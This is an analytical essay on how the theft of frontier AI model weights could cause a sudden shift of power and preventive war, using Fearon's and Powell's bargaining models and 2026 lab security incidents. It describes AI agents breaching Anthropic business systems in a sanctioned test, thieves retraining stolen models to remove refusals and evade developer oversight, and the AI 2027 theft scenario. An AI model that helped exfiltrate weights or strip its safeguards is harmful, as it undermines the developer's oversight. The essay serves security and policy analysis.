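# Model theft, sudden shifts of power and the risk of war

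## Model theft and the bargaining explanation of war

Model theft is the copying of a trained AI model without its owner's permission. The developer loses commercially because the thief gets cheaply what the developer spent heavily to make. Governments also worry about theft because the strongest models can now do work that is directly useful to armies and intelligence services. US officials have disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, built software that can break some of the encryption protecting banks, communications and national security information, as Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. A state that stole such a model might immediately gain capabilities that would otherwise have taken it months or years to build. Since the 1990s, political scientists who treat war as a breakdown in bargaining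 have argued that large, sudden gains in power can lead to wars that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

The "leader" is the state whose developers have the strongest models, and the "follower" is the rival state that might steal them. In late 2026 the United States is the leader, and American officials usually have China in mind as the follower.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. They start out encoding nothing useful. The developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs, which can occupy whole data centres for months. The trained weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone who copies those files and has enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training.

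A navy that loses a ship to an enemy is one ship weaker, but a leading developer whose model weights have been copied can still run its model exactly as before. It loses all or part of its lead, and recovering the stolen weights won't restore that lead because the thief can make more copies with almost no effort. The developer may also fail to notice the theft, because nothing is missing.

The owner of a stolen model loses control over how people use the copy. Someone who uses a model through the developer's service has to work within its safeguards, and the developer can watch for misuse and close the account. A thief who has the weights can use the model without this supervision and can train it further, including to stop it from refusing requests.

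Still, a developer's strength depends on more than the weights. The thief needs computing power, and how much depends on the use. A modest cluster of chips can run a few copies of a model, but thousands of copies running continuously on weapons research or cyber operations would fill large data centres. The thief also lacks the staff who built the model and know how they prepared the data and which experiments failed. Leading developers release improved models every few months, so a stolen copy falls behind newer models unless the thief can improve it or steal again. A model able to do AI research might make up for some of the missing staff, but it would need computing power for that too.

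### Distillation and other ways to catch up

Followers also have slower ways of catching up, such as distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower puts a very large number of questions to the leader's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, but accepted that distillation is also a legitimate research technique.

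People sometimes call distillation theft as well, and it may break a developer's terms of use, but the follower trains on the leader's answers and never holds its weights. The follower must already have a decent model and the computing power to train it, and it picks up only the abilities that show in those answers. It also needs access to the leader's model, so it can't distill one kept for internal use unless someone breaks in. A follower that copies the weights gets everything the model can do in one step, even if the developer has never released the model.

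Distillation is one part of capability diffusion, the spread of AI ability to followers, which also happens through publication, hiring, open models and the followers' own research. Developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to download. Diffusion usually takes months or years, and the leader can see much of it happening. A theft could transfer a comparable amount of ability in days, without the leader knowing. That difference in speed may matter more to the risk of war than whether the follower broke a law.

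### The public record up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no leading laboratory is publicly known to have lost the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Several have had intrusions or suspected spying, and two cases became public in October 2026.

Federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, which officials described as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors did not say in their complaint what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI dismissed him and said that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November 2026 that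 he had pleaded not guilty.

In the Anthropic case, a startup called Cathedral used AI agents to test the company's security under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Chowdhary (2026) writes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models in under twelve hours. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that Cathedral had not reached customer conversations, source code or model weights.

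Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all of its testing, while Cathedral maintains that it kept its access to the minimum. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports Anthropic's further claim that Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to business products from other suppliers. If so, Cathedral did not get through the defences closest to the weights. But an intelligence service, with years to spend and no rules to follow, could be a much more capable attacker than a young company that wants to publicise a weakness. More worryingly, an unnamed US official inferred that if newcomers could get this far, Chinese hackers might not be far behind, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked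 Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026).

The nearest thing to a confirmed theft of weights happened at Fireworks AI, which provides AI tools and infrastructure to other businesses and does not build frontier models. It suffered two break-ins in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the company's investigators attributed the first to a well-known criminal group seeking money. Fireworks at first detected no access to customers' models, but in November it confirmed that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according to 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*. Incomplete weights from a hosting company's customers would not alter the balance between great powers, but the case shows that criminals, who have fewer resources than a state, can reach such files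 when a company has not fully secured the systems that hold them.

The lack of a confirmed theft of a frontier model should probably not give much comfort. The statements about OpenAI and Anthropic come from the companies themselves, which know their systems best but also have every reason to reassure customers and the government. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed, and a state that had stolen one would gain little by announcing it. Outside experts also think the defences are inadequate. Mehta, citing the Financial Times, reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on a five-level scale that the research organisation RAND uses for how well a company protects its weights. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, considers that well below what would stop a highly capable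 state such as China. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers with advanced techniques. Rosen's remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks and letting fewer employees see sensitive material, and both could slow the work that keeps the leader ahead.

Model theft from a leading laboratory is a realistic possibility, but there is no confirmed example to learn from. Understanding why states fight helps us judge how such a theft might affect relations between two hostile states.

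### Why war is a puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, sets out a problem that many older accounts of war had passed over. Disputes over territory, resources or influence don't by themselves explain why states fight, because war kills people and destroys wealth, leaving the two sides with less to divide afterwards. Some peaceful division should therefore leave both better off than war would, and it is hard to see why rational leaders don't find it. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which builds on Fearon's work, calls this the inefficiency puzzle.

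A small example shows the reasoning. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that the leader and the follower dispute something that they can divide in any proportion, and that a war would end with one of them taking all of it. The follower would win with probability 0.4 and the leader with probability 0.6. Fighting would destroy 10% of the stakes, whoever won. In Powell's notation, *p* is the follower's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction destroyed, so that:

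- war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the follower;
- war is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the leader.

The follower does better than it would in war under any settlement that gives it more than 36% of the stakes, and the leader does better if it keeps more than 54%, which leaves the follower less than 46%. Any settlement that gives the follower between 36% and 46% is therefore better for both than war, and these settlements make up the bargaining range. The range is ten percentage points wide because war would destroy 10% of the stakes, and a more destructive war would widen it. If fighting destroyed half of the stakes, the range would run from 20% to 70%.

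The range also explains when a state will demand a change. If the follower now holds 40%, neither side can improve its position by fighting. If it holds only 30%, it would rather fight, since war is worth 36% to it. The leader's best reply is to concede six points, which leaves it with 64% instead of the 54% it could expect from war. The ten-point difference is again the destruction avoided. The same logic holds however strong the follower becomes. With a 90% chance of victory, the follower would demand 81%, and the leader would still do better to keep 19% than to fight for an expected 9%. Powell shows that the satisfied state always prefers concession to war, as long as both sides know the odds and can rely on the bargain.

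That conclusion is plainly false as a description of history. Something must stop states from reaching the bargain or from keeping it.

### Private information

Fearon's two main explanations for war are private information and the commitment problem. Private information is what one state knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Telling the other side would not help, because each state has a motive to mislead. A weak state may get a better offer by claiming to be strong, so states have good reason to doubt a rival's claims of strength even when they are true.

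A secret theft would create this kind of uncertainty. Suppose that the follower's chance of winning is 0.4 without a stolen model and 0.5 with one, and that the leader doesn't know whether a theft has taken place. The leader makes a single offer, and the follower either accepts it or goes to war. To be sure of peace, the leader must offer 45%, the value of war to a follower with the stolen model, and keep 55%. It could instead offer 36%, the value of war to a follower without one. If there was no theft, the follower accepts and the leader keeps 64%. If there was one, the follower fights, and the leader can expect only 45%. A leader that puts the chance of a theft at 30% expects about 58% from the low offer, which is more than the certain 55%, so it makes that offer and runs a 30% risk of war. In this example, the low offer is better for the leader whenever it thinks the chance of a theft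 is below about 47%.

The follower could in principle prove that it has the model and ask for better terms. But the proof might show the leader how the theft happened, or prompt it to retaliate. A follower that had stolen nothing might also try to bluff. Satellites can photograph tanks and data centres, but they can't show what a model running inside a data centre can do.

Private information does not fully explain war. Fighting should reveal what each side is hiding, and so end quickly, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Fearon later argued that by that point the two sides generally understand each other's capabilities and resolve well. Powell adds the case of Britain in the 1930s, whose ministers began the decade's crises unsure how much Hitler wanted and made growing concessions in the hope of satisfying him. They became more willing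 to fight as they grew more certain of his aims, whereas if uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning those aims should have led to a settlement. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east.

### The commitment problem

A commitment problem exists when a settlement better than war is available but fails because one side will later have reason to break it. States have no higher court or police force to enforce their agreements, so an agreement lasts only while both sides prefer it to fighting, which depends on how strong they are at the time.

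Suppose both states know the follower will soon be much stronger. They can easily find a division that suits today's balance of power, but once the follower has grown, it will be able to demand more. The leader will then have to give way or fight from a worse position. The follower may sincerely promise never to press its advantage, and may even wish it could make that promise binding, since this would spare it a war now. But the leader has to consider what a stronger follower will want later, in other circumstances and perhaps under other rulers. If the leader expects to lose more by waiting than by fighting today, it has a reason to attack while its chances are better. Better intelligence or franker diplomacy would not solve this problem, because neither side has misjudged the other.

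Scholars call a war of this kind a preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A state starts a preemptive war to forestall an attack it thinks is near. Powell traces both to the same cause, along with disputes over things that confer power, such as Czechoslovakia's fate in the Munich crisis of 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. A bargain over access to frontier models would resemble those disputes, because whatever the leader conceded would strengthen the follower's bargaining position in the next round.

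Fearon also considered whether wars happen because some prizes are hard to divide. Powell argues that this is also a commitment problem. In the running example, the states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the follower having a 40% chance of winning. The draw would be worth 40% of the prize's value to the follower and 60% to the leader, more than either could expect from war. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

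The balance of power between states changes all the time, mostly without war. In Powell's account, the danger comes from large, rapid shifts, and how large and rapid they must be depends partly on the costs of war. Model theft could cause such a shift because it could give a rival a great deal of ability very quickly. The shift would be unusual, though, because the follower would gain without the leader losing anything it had, and the follower might gain less than it hoped if it lacked the computing power to use the copy. Even without a theft, a leader that expected one, or wrongly believed that its rival already had the weights, would be as tempted to act early as a leader whose model had been stolen. Does a theft, or the fear of one, create the kind of shift in power that Fearon and Powell describe?

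## How large and how fast a shift of power must be to cause war

A coming shift of power leads to war when the state about to gain cannot credibly offer its rival as much as the rival could win by fighting today. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) turned this comparison into a formal condition that also covers coups, civil wars and party politics. Powell (2006) worked out what the condition implies for war.

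### What a rising follower can offer

So far the leader and the follower have divided a single prize. To study promises about the future, suppose they instead divide a stream of benefits, such as the yearly revenue from a disputed territory. The stream yields one unit in each round, and the two states bargain again every round. Both care somewhat less about later rounds than about the present one. A unit in the next round is worth δ units now, where δ is the discount factor and is close to one for a patient state. The whole stream is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which Powell calls *B*. If δ is 0.9, *B* is 10.

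Either state can stop bargaining and go to war. The winner then takes the whole stream for good, less the fraction *d* that the fighting destroys. Let M₁(t) be what the follower can expect from a war that starts in round t, and M₂(t) what the leader can expect. If the follower's chance of winning is *p*:

- M₁(t) = *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ)
- M₂(t) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ)

Each state can secure its amount whatever the other does, so neither will accept a peace that is worth less to it.

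Now suppose both states know that *p* will rise in the next round. The leader will keep the peace only if the follower's offer is worth at least M₂(t). The follower would gladly pay, because peace saves what war would destroy, but there is a ceiling on what it can credibly offer:

- In this round it can give up everything, which is one unit.
- From the next round on, it can promise only what it will be unable to take by force. The stream will then be worth *B*, and the follower will be able to secure M₁(t+1) of it by fighting. That leaves *B* − M₁(t+1) for the leader, which is worth δ[*B* − M₁(t+1)] today.

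The leader would not believe a larger promise, since the follower would have reason to break it as soon as it was stronger. The leader therefore fights if

M₂(t) > 1 + δ[*B* − M₁(t+1)].

One unit now plus the discounted value of everything later makes up the whole stream, so 1 + δ*B* equals *B*, and the right-hand side becomes *B* − δM₁(t+1). Moving δM₁(t+1) to the left and subtracting M₁(t) from both sides gives Powell's condition:

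δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > *B* − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

War follows when the shift in power between one round and the next (the left-hand side) is larger than the bargaining surplus (the right-hand side). The shift is how much more the follower could get from a war in the next round than from one in this round. The surplus is everything there is to divide less what the two states could get by fighting, which in this model equals what war would destroy.

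The 2004 article also gives a version of the condition that adds what the leader can take now to the discounted value of what the follower will be able to take in the next round. If the sum exceeds *B*, no division can satisfy both. This cannot happen when the balance of power is stable, because both claims then rest on the same odds and war destroys something, so they add up to less than the whole. Even deep hostility therefore never meets the condition without a shift in power.

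For very patient states the condition becomes much simpler. Write Δ for the rise in the follower's chance of winning. Putting the war values into the condition and letting δ approach one leaves

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is the extra share the follower will be able to demand, and the right side is the share both states save by not fighting.

### A theft in the running example

Suppose a theft will raise the follower's chance of winning from 0.4 in this round to 0.7 in the next, where it will stay. War would destroy 10% of the stakes, as before. The left-hand side is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the right-hand side is 0.10, so the leader fights.

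Comparing shares gives the same result. A war now is worth 54% of the stream to the leader. After the shift, the follower will be able to insist on 63%, so the leader can get at most 37% in peace. That is 17 points less than the leader would get from war now, which equals the 27 points the follower gains from the shift minus the 10 points lost in a war.

A patient leader gives almost no weight to the one round in which the follower could offer it everything. With a discount factor of 0.9, that round counts for more, but not enough to make waiting better than war. The leader can expect 5.4 units out of a total of 10 from war. If it waits, it gets one unit now and at most 3.7 from the next round on, which are worth 3.33 today, for a total of 4.33. Waiting would be the better choice only if the discount factor were below about 0.73.

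Patience therefore makes war more likely here, whereas in many models of cooperation, players who expect to meet again treat each other better because each can punish the other's cheating later. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley based a laboratory test on a bargaining model in which the players' strength changes. The model predicts that players will waste more when they are more likely to meet again, because a longer future worsens the commitment problem.

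Speed matters because the condition counts only the shift from one round to the next. A round lasts as long as the states need to agree on new terms and carry them out. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) describes a rapid shift as one that leaves no time to negotiate before the advantage has passed. If the same 30 points were spread over six rounds, at five points a round, no round would meet the condition, since 0.05 × 0.9 is only 0.045.

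The leader in this example fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the follower is stronger, not because it expects the follower to attack it later. Fearon makes this point about declining states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He illustrates it with 1914, when German and Austrian leaders saw Russia's military power growing and worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but once it was strong enough that Austria had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy, it would have been drawn into pursuing one.

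Even so, Fearon does not think this logic produced the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and he suggests that fear of decline mainly made them more willing to take the risk. He cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war. He also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Both could be right if preventive motives are common but usually lead to war only in combination with another cause.

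### How the cost of war sets the threshold

Rearranging the simple form shows that a shift larger than *d*/(1 − *d*) is sufficient for war between patient states. The last column applies this threshold to a follower that starts with a 0.4 chance of winning.

| Fraction of the stakes that war destroys (*d*) | Shift needed (Δ greater than) | The follower's chance must rise from 0.4 to more than |
|---|---|---|
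| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No shift is large enough |

The threshold rises faster than the destructiveness of war, for two reasons. A more destructive war gives the states more to save by staying at peace. It also makes the follower's threats less valuable, so a given rise in its chance of winning adds less to its share.

A follower whose chance of winning starts at 0.4 can gain at most 0.6, because a probability can't exceed 1. This maximum shift meets the condition only if 0.6 × (1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, which requires *d* to be below 0.375. When *d* is exactly 0.375, a follower certain to win could demand 62.5% of the stakes, leaving the leader 37.5%. A war today would also be worth 37.5% to the leader, which would have a 60% chance of winning the 62.5% that survives the fighting. If war would destroy more than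 37.5% of the stakes, the leader does better to wait, even if the follower would then be certain to win a war.

Powell's condition is sufficient for war but not necessary, so a smaller shift can also cause war. The condition assumes the best case for the leader, in which it keeps the whole surplus after the follower has grown stronger. In the running example, both sides would then prefer any division that left the leader between 27% and 37% to war, and the condition uses the 37%. If the follower kept the whole surplus, the leader would get only 27%. With a discount factor of 0.9, a shift of about 17 points is enough to cause war if the leader can count on the surplus, but about six points are enough if the follower makes every offer and keeps the surplus. This is why Powell describes bargaining power as a cushion against adverse shifts.

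Powell himself has doubts about whether shifts of this size are realistic. In an earlier book, he suggested that differences in economic growth move the military balance too slowly to cause war in this way, although he recognised that it is extremely hard to choose plausible numbers for such a simple model. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he concedes that the condition seems to require a very large shift, and adds that states can offset part of a shock by spending more on arms.

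Powell's strongest statistical evidence comes from American state politics rather than war. Studies by Rui de Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh found that parties which expect to lose power tend to adopt rules that make their policies harder to undo. Powell accepts that the comparison has limits. A few seats can suddenly give the other party control of a legislature, because the rules give a bare majority so much power. No rule that clear governs the balance of power between countries, and he leaves open how much the mechanism matters in practice. A stolen model would at least be a better candidate for a sudden shift than economic growth.

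### First strikes and strategic concessions

The same condition applies to the two other commitment problems that Powell groups with preventive war: the temptation to strike first and bargaining over sources of power.

Fearon compares states that gain by striking first to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f* and being attacked first lowers it by *f*. If the leader keeps talking, the follower can strike first, which raises the follower's chance of winning from *p* − *f* to *p* + *f*, a shift of 2*f*. No settlement is stable if 2*f*(1 − *d*) exceeds *d*, which is the earlier condition with 2*f* in place of Δ.

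In the running example, a first-strike advantage of six percentage points is enough to cause war. The follower could win with probability 0.46 by striking first, so it would need 41.4% of the stakes to hold back. The leader could win with probability 0.66 by striking first, so it would need 59.4%. Together they would need 100.8% of the stakes, which is more than there is to divide. A model that made surprise cyberattacks much more effective could create this danger for both states, even if they held identical copies and neither had gained on the other.

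Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. In July 1914 European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then, and attacking first became a pressing concern only late in the crisis. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other obstacles to peace harder to overcome.

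Fearon uses Finland in 1939 to illustrate bargaining over sources of power. Stalin wanted a few small Finnish islands, apparently to protect Leningrad. Finland refused because it feared he would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war that, in Fearon's view, both clearly wished to avoid.

In a 1996 paper that Powell discusses, Fearon found that a weaker state will not always fight to avoid a concession of this kind. If each small concession changes the odds of victory only a little, the stronger side can ask for a series of them, each just acceptable to the weaker side, and the states never fight. Bargaining breaks down only where a small concession produces a sudden jump in the odds, as it might if the next strip of land contained a mountain pass.

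In Fearon's version, a jump of any size could lead to war. Powell traces this result to a technical feature of the model, which makes the costs of war negligible relative to the benefits as the states grow more patient. If war always destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, and the state making the concession has the bargaining power, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause war, the same threshold as in the table. If *d* is 0.1, the pass would have to be worth about 11 points. If the state demanding the concession has the bargaining power, even a small jump can cause war.

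A leader bargaining over AI could probably make some concessions gradually, such as selling the follower more chips or allowing it more use of a hosted model. Handing over the weights would be more like giving up a mountain pass, a concession made all at once.

### What the condition assumes

Powell's derivation assumes, among other things, that both states expect the shift and agree on how large it will be. A theft may not meet all of these conditions. The leader has no reason to fight if it never suspects the theft. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the scholars' blog Political Violence at a Glance, reports Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that a fully visible arms build-up would never lead to preventive war, because the rival would deter the build-up in advance.

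The shift must also still lie ahead. Once the follower's chance of winning has reached 0.7 and will go no higher, the condition no longer holds. Even if the leader regrets having waited, a war would now bring it only 27%, so it does better to concede 63% and keep 37%. The danger is therefore greatest after the leader learns of a theft, or comes to expect one, and before the follower has turned the stolen model into usable power. The leader may have no time to prepare an attack if that takes the follower a few days, but it has both a motive and an opportunity if that takes a year.

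A shift of power causes war only if war can also stop it. In the bargaining model, a victorious leader eliminates its rival and never has to bargain with it again. Victory might not end the threat from a stolen AI model, because even if an attack destroyed the data centres that run it, the follower could keep copies of the weights in many places and start again once it had found more computing power. Suppose a victorious leader had a 50% chance of ending the threat for good, and otherwise had to bargain over what was left with a follower whose chance of winning was now 0.7. War would then be worth about 37% to the leader instead of 54%, which makes it no better than waiting. In this example, a leader that put its chance of lasting success after a victory below 50% would keep the peace, although the shift was just as large.

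The model also treats each state as a single person, whereas governments have rivals at home. Powell shows that a ruling faction may prefer war if victory would help it stay in power, even when the country as a whole would be better off at peace. Suppose the governing faction in the leader state keeps 80% of whatever the country gets and leaves 20% to its opponents, with the shares reversed if it loses office. Its chance of staying in power is 50% in peacetime and 70% after a victorious war. Powell's model then implies that the faction would rather fight than accept less than about 67% of the stakes for its country. The follower, with a 0.4 chance of winning, would concede no more than 64%. The two states therefore go to war even though the balance of power between them isn't shifting. The war is caused by a shift of power within the leader state, because the faction weakens its own position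 by accepting peace.

Finally, the condition leaves out the cost of staying armed, which Powell treats as a separate cause of war. Two states may find peace so expensive to maintain that one of them would rather fight a war to end the expense. In the simplest version, this happens if war would destroy less than the two states together spend on deterring each other. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the United States had to bear the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely, this might drive it to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that it might then have to consider whether to start a war at the best available moment. A leading state that had to guard its laboratories and outspend its rival for decades could reason in the same way, even if no model were stolen.

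### How the fighting ends

In Powell's basic model, war is a lottery that leaves one winner and one loser. But Leventoğlu and Slantchev find that 67 of the 104 wars between states that they count from 1816 to 1991 (64%) ended short of total military victory. They argue that this is a serious gap in the theory. If two states can stop fighting while the commitment problem remains, they could presumably have lived with it from the start, in which case it did not cause the war. A full explanation has to show how fighting removes the problem.

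Their own model replaces the lottery with a series of battles. Each side has its own resources, and the two dispute a further prize. They can negotiate before every battle, but either can break a settlement by launching a surprise attack. Peace lasts only if each side can credibly threaten to answer such an attack with a war long enough to make it unprofitable. But both would want to settle again at the next opportunity, so neither believes the other's threat of a long war. Each battle uses up resources, which leaves less to gain from a surprise attack. Eventually the threat of even a short war is enough to deter one, and the two sides can make peace.

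In their worked example, each side starts with 30 units and the prize is worth 12. Each battle costs each side one unit and carries an 18% chance that one of them will collapse. For the first five rounds, no settlement could last, even if both sides could convincingly threaten to fight to the end. For the next seven rounds, such a threat would keep the peace, but neither side would believe it. If both survive twelve battles, they settle in the thirteenth round, having together spent 24 units, twice the prize's value. If they divide the prize and their remaining units equally, each has 24 units. Either could have kept 30 by giving up the prize at the beginning.

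Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that a large, rapid shift is not enough to cause war. This contradicts Powell less than it may seem to, because he measures power by what each side can secure over the whole course of a conflict, which already depends on how long the two sides would go on fighting. Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model shows how destruction can make a settlement possible, but the numbers in their example don't reproduce the historical record. With an 18% risk of collapse in each battle, both sides survive all twelve only about 9% of the time, so most wars fought on these terms would end in one side's collapse.

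Powell (2012), in *Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power*, models a state consolidating its power. He argues that one function of fighting is to forestall an adverse shift, and the factions in his model fight when power is shifting rapidly. On this view, a war could end without a total victory once the shift had stopped. A war over a stolen AI model might end if the leader destroyed enough of the follower's computing power to make the copy useless for some years, though the problem would return as the follower rebuilt.

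Uncertainty could make such a war harder to end. Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011), in *Information, Commitment, and War*, combine shifting power with private information and find that what the two sides learn by fighting can prolong a war instead of ending it. A state's aims grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will become unacceptably strong. A leading state that attacked on suspicion of a theft, and then found proof during the war that its rival had the weights, would have more reason to keep fighting than it had to start the war.

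## The view that a stolen model would create a dangerous jump in power

A follower that copied a leading model might gain in days what the leader had spent months and billions of dollars building. On the most alarming view of model theft, this would be the kind of large, sudden shift in power that can lead to war in Fearon's and Powell's bargaining theory, because the leader would have reason to fight before the follower could use its copy. No author seems to have argued at length that a theft could itself start a war, so the case has to draw on that theory, on work about states that try to build superintelligence, and on a well-known scenario in which China steals an American model.

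### What the follower would gain

Stealing a model can erase no more than the lead its developer's country already has. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely caught up in quality.

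If the best released models are this close, stealing one of them would change little. An unreleased model is more valuable to steal, as Lohn (2026) argued in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available at the time, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. AI companies also held thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which made them even more tempting targets. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that stealing weights could let a rival close a gap quickly and at minimal cost.

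A model that can do AI research would also speed up the thief's later progress. Forecasters express this speedup as a multiplier, where 1.5 means that a developer makes as much research progress in a week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, measured in the progress its researchers would make without AI, and its best model triples its research speed. Over the next six months, the leader makes 18 months of progress and the follower, which has no such model, makes six, so the lead grows to 18 months. If the follower instead steals the model at the start, the lead disappears at once, but the follower has fewer chips, so the copy only doubles its research speed. After six months it has made 12 months of progress and the leader 18, so it is six months behind instead of 18. Half of that 12-month improvement comes from the ability it copied and half from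 the faster research that followed.

Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a small initial lead could grow rapidly once one side has automated AI research, because each improvement would help produce the next. Even a small lead could therefore be worth fighting over. A leader that expected this growth would expect to lose much more from a theft than its current lead of a few months.

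### Three moments at which war could start

The theft of a model could give a state a reason to fight before the theft happened, after the theft but before the follower had put the model to use, or while the follower's advantage lasted.

The leader may fear a theft before one happens. In the running example, a war now is worth 54% of the stakes to a patient leader. Waiting is worth at most 64% if no theft happens and at most 37% if one does. War is therefore the better choice if it would prevent the shift in power and the leader thinks the chance of a theft is above about 37%.

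This is probably the least convincing of the three cases, because better security costs far less than a war. The leader would have to believe that it could not protect its models in time, though that belief would not be absurd. Dean (2025) estimates in *Security Forecast* that even a top-priority government effort would need about a year to take a leading company from resisting skilled criminals to resisting the most capable states. At a workshop on AI security, 15 of the 27 people polled doubted that six months would be enough, even with a budget of more than $100 billion.

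Powell's condition implies that the leader's motive is strongest after the theft but before the follower has put the model to use, which may take some time. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cautions that even a state that built human-level AI would not automatically become dominant, since it would first have to turn that capability into wealth, power and influence. A follower that stole a model would have to do the same.

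If the stolen model speeds up the follower's research, the leader can't assume that the shift in power will be limited to what that model can do. The follower also loses nothing by waiting, because it can use the time to protect its data centres. A bargain would be hard to reach because the follower could offer to delete the weights but could not prove that it had kept no other copy.

Once the follower is using the stolen model, the leader has less reason to attack, but the follower may now have a reason to do so. The follower's advantage fades as the leader builds better models. Suppose the follower's chance of winning a war will soon drop from 0.7 back to 0.4. A war now is worth 63% of the stakes to the follower, but after the drop it could hold at most 46% in peace. This 17-point loss is the same size as the one that gave the leader a reason to fight before the shift.

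This expected decline also gives the leader a stronger reason to fight early. If the follower's advantage were permanent, the leader could concede and keep up to 37%. If the advantage is about to fade, the leader should expect the follower to attack while it is strongest, and that war would be worth only 27% to the leader, compared with 54% for fighting at the outset. In this model, a temporary advantage can therefore be more dangerous than a permanent one, but only if it fades quickly. A loss of five points a round would be too gradual to meet Powell's condition.

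### The theft in AI 2027

The most detailed account of such a theft is in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI takes over AI research. Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They call the scenario their best guess, but only one of many possible futures.

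In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders have to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one and risk being locked out.

They wait until February 2027, then steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain has kept for its own use. The model can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. It is only slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, and its owner can run thousands of copies at once. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House.

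The president adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do little immediate damage, because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power into a heavily protected zone and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

Dean, who also co-wrote the scenario, estimates how many times faster AI makes each company's research on algorithms:

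| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent's research runs at 80% of OpenBrain's speed two months after the theft. By August it runs at 40%, mainly because DeepCent has much less computing power. These figures also leave out the half of AI progress that AI 2027 attributes to growth in computing power, which a thief can't copy along with the weights.

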